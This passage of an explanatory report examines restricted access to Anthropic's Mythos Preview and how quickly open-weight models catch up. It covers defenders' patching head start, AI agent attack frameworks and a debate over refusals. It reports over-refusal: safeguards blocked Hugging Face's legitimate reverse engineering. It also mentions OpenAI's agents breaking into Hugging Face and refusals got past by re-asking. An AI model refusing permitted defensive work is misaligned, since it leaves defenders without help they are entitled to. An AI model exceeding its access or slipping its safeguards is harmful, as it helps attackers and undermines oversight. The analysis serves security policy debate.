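On the same assumptions, an organisation that gained access on 6 October, the day Anthropic began taking applications, would have no head start. The calculation gives −47 days, so even a flaw found on the first day would stay open at some utilities until 18 January. The fix would still be worth installing, since attackers would not reach every utility in the first seven weeks.

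Installing patches faster can make up for late access. If the utilities took 14 days instead of 90, both would gain 76 days, and the October one would have a head start of 29 days. The NCSC has pressed for this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. The NCSC now recommends installing patches within hours on systems that have to stay exposed to the internet, Diario TI reported.

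### How quickly others catch up

Within weeks of Mythos Preview finishing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By August, four publicly released closed models had done so, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Developers still controlled these models and kept safeguards on the public versions, so their release did not end the protected period. But it made the restrictions on Mythos Preview less valuable, since an attacker with a good jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would have had a similar tool.

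AISI measures the lag of open-weight models by finding the closed model that each one performs most like. In July it published results for two Chinese models:

| Open-weight model | On short cyber tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

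AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones suggests it was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives less weight to results from its cyber ranges because it has few of them, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps. The lag looks similar for AI in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models 4 to 8 months behind closed ones.

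Anthropic's forecast was about many companies having models like Mythos, which they could do without publishing the weights, whereas AISI counted only models that anyone can already download.

AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones also comes from comparisons with closed models released before Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large improvement. AISI warns that this estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. If they made it after the same lag, they would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

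The next table shows how much the useful head start, in days, varies with the choice of estimate for three dates of access, again assuming 104 days to write and install a fix.

| When an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview | Access from 7 April | Access from 2 June | Access from 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 (AISI's shortest lag) | 18 | −38 | −164 |
| 7 November 2026 (AISI's longest lag) | 110 | 54 | −72 |
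| 2 December 2026 (Anthropic's earliest date) | 135 | 79 | −47 |
| 2 June 2027 (Anthropic's latest date) | 317 | 261 | 135 |

The first partners had some head start under every estimate, but organisations that had to wait until October have a head start only if open models take much longer to catch up than the lag AISI measured.

### Kimi K3 compared with Mythos Preview

The first row of the table was probably too pessimistic. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. AISI and CAISI tested it in July and updated their results on 12 August. Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, but had not reached Mythos Preview's level.

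| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview in April | Leading US models in the joint assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 22 | 28.5 |
| Completed attempts | – | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran code of its choice | – | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |

The completed attempts alone are weak evidence of a gap. If Kimi K3 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally good, Mythos Preview would still come out at least this far ahead by chance almost 30% of the time. ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, provides stronger evidence. The joint assessment didn't give a separate figure for Mythos Preview on this benchmark, but OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol competitive with it there, so Kimi K3 was probably well behind Mythos Preview too.

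Kimi K3 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February that averaged 16 steps. This puts Kimi K3 five to six months behind, in line with AISI's earlier estimate. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If Kimi K3 succeeded 10% of the time on a network like The Last Ones and Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would have about the same chance of at least one success, roughly 65%, as three with Mythos Preview. Extra attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude Opus model. But repeated attempts on a real network are more likely to set off an alarm, and they don't help with a task the model can't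 do at all.

The protected period therefore ends gradually. An open-weight model can do the easier parts of an attack months before it can write the hardest exploits. Safeguards do little to delay this. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

Closed models have also kept improving. The newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts went to Anthropic's partners too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents this as evidence of rapid progress since April. Each such advance starts a new protected period. Diario TI reported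 that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so on that forecast its protected period would last about 4 to 16 months.

### What attackers were using in November

The attacks that the NCSC described in late 2026 did not need a model as strong as Mythos. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an NCSC blog post about AI agents that tried to find and exploit weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing services in quick succession. Some of the attacks interrupted services, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside the network. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used common tools, but attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

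The attackers ran these models inside frameworks, which are programs that direct a group of agents. ARTEX, the best known, began as a legitimate tool for penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The frameworks look for easy targets such as default or leaked passwords, poorly protected APIs and configuration mistakes. The security company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. Some may belong to legitimate testers, so these figures show how widely the tools have spread rather than how many attacks took place.

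PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks also described agents that scan exposed systems, test logins and adapt when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported that the NCSC's annual review found Russian hackers were adapting and retraining open-source models for intelligence work instead of building their own.

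Restricting access to Mythos does almost nothing to stop an agent that logs in with a default password. The NCSC's advice is more useful here because it works whatever model the attacker has. It includes taking unneeded services off the internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting *honeytokens*, decoys such as fake passwords that no legitimate user would touch. Using one sets off an alarm, and an agent may waste time on it.

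The NCSC's findings do not show that limits on the strongest models are useless, because any attacks the limits prevented would not appear in them. Suppose attackers want to carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 950 use familiar weaknesses and 50 would need a model like Mythos. If the limits prevent all 50, the NCSC sees only the 950 simple attacks. It would see the same 950 if stronger models were no use to attackers and nobody had wanted to carry out the other 50.

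The NCSC may also miss the most capable attackers. A framework that tries hundreds of weaknesses in a few minutes is easy to notice, but someone with an unknown flaw may need only one quiet attempt. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the annual review found 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. These routes are familiar, but the figure does not show that 88% of incidents involved old flaws, because an attacker can use a new flaw to get through a public-facing application.

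Resellers usually sell access to closed models, so some attackers who buy from them still depend on a developer's servers. Better account checks and monitoring could stop these attackers, or at least push them towards open models.

### Do the limits handicap defenders?

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use unrestricted open-weight models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some researchers were switching from American models to open ones, some of them Chinese.

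When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These were the safeguards on public models, so Daybreak Blue might not have refused the same work, but the case shows why a security team should get approved before it needs to respond to an attack.

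A defender can download the same open-weight model as the attacker, so a restricted model's refusals don't have to leave her with a weaker tool. They can still delay her, possibly while an intruder is already in the network, because she may have to find the hardware, learn how to use a second model and persuade her employer to allow it. Once she switches, the restricted model's developer can also no longer see her work.

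More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign it. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published by the security newsletter Risky Business and written before Kimi K3 came out, went further. It argued that the debate was moot because open models were improving quickly and researchers were getting better at finding bugs with weaker ones. Kimi K3's failure to complete a single full exploit on ExploitBench suggests that this conclusion was premature, because attackers who could use only open models still lacked a capability that Mythos had.

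Developers argue for restricting their strongest models partly because of that difference. In tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder. On AISI's short tasks, the best open-weight model in June performed about as well as Opus 4.6. If the two also performed about equally on XBOW's tests, an attacker who switched from the open-weight model to Mythos Preview would miss about half as many flaws.

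But this evidence also supports the researchers. The more the strongest models can do, the more an honest defender loses when they refuse to help. The evidence is a good reason to keep attackers out, but it doesn't show that developers should limit what vetted defenders can do.

The developers also argue that delay gives software owners time to fix flaws. Mozilla's Firefox fixes support this, but few of the flaws reported in open-source software have known patches, which suggests that many owners have not used the time.

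### What evidence each side needs

The researchers need to show that the limits get in the way of ordinary defensive work. The figure that seems to help them most comes from OpenAI's test of advanced attack techniques, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of requests under Daybreak Blue. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes these as requests that defenders usually make, but Blue is not meant to allow the techniques tested.

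A better test would give similar security teams the same tasks, such as analysing malware, confirming a flaw and checking that a workaround stops an attack. One team would use Daybreak Blue, another an open-weight model without safeguards, and a third Daybreak Red. If the open-weight team completed more tasks correctly than the Blue team, or worked much faster, the complaint would be justified. If the Blue team did better despite the model's refusals, the limits would be irritating but would not put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers with open models.

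OpenAI could also test the best open-weight model on the requests that Blue refuses. If that model completed a task reliably, refusing the task to a vetted defender would protect very little. If it failed, the refusal might be keeping a real capability from attackers who had gained access to a Blue account. OpenAI would have to repeat the comparison with each major open release, because a limit that made sense when GLM-5.2 was the best open model might not after Kimi K3.

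The developers need to show how much more harm an attacker could do with their strongest model than with an open one. AISI's ranges measure only what models do alone, and Zorz noted that AISI's Zero Energy tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A trial could give people with similar skills either the restricted model or the best open one and compare how far they get in a simulated attack.

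Developers could test whether delay leads to repairs by waiting until an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, then running it on software as it stood in April 2026. Suppose it found 100 serious flaws and users had already installed fixes for 70 of them. Owners would have made some of those repairs without the delay. To estimate roughly how many, developers could run the same test on similar software that nobody had scanned with Mythos. If users there had installed fixes for 40 of every 100 flaws, early access would account for about 30 of the 70 repairs. The 30 unfixed flaws in the first test would still be open to anyone who downloaded the model.
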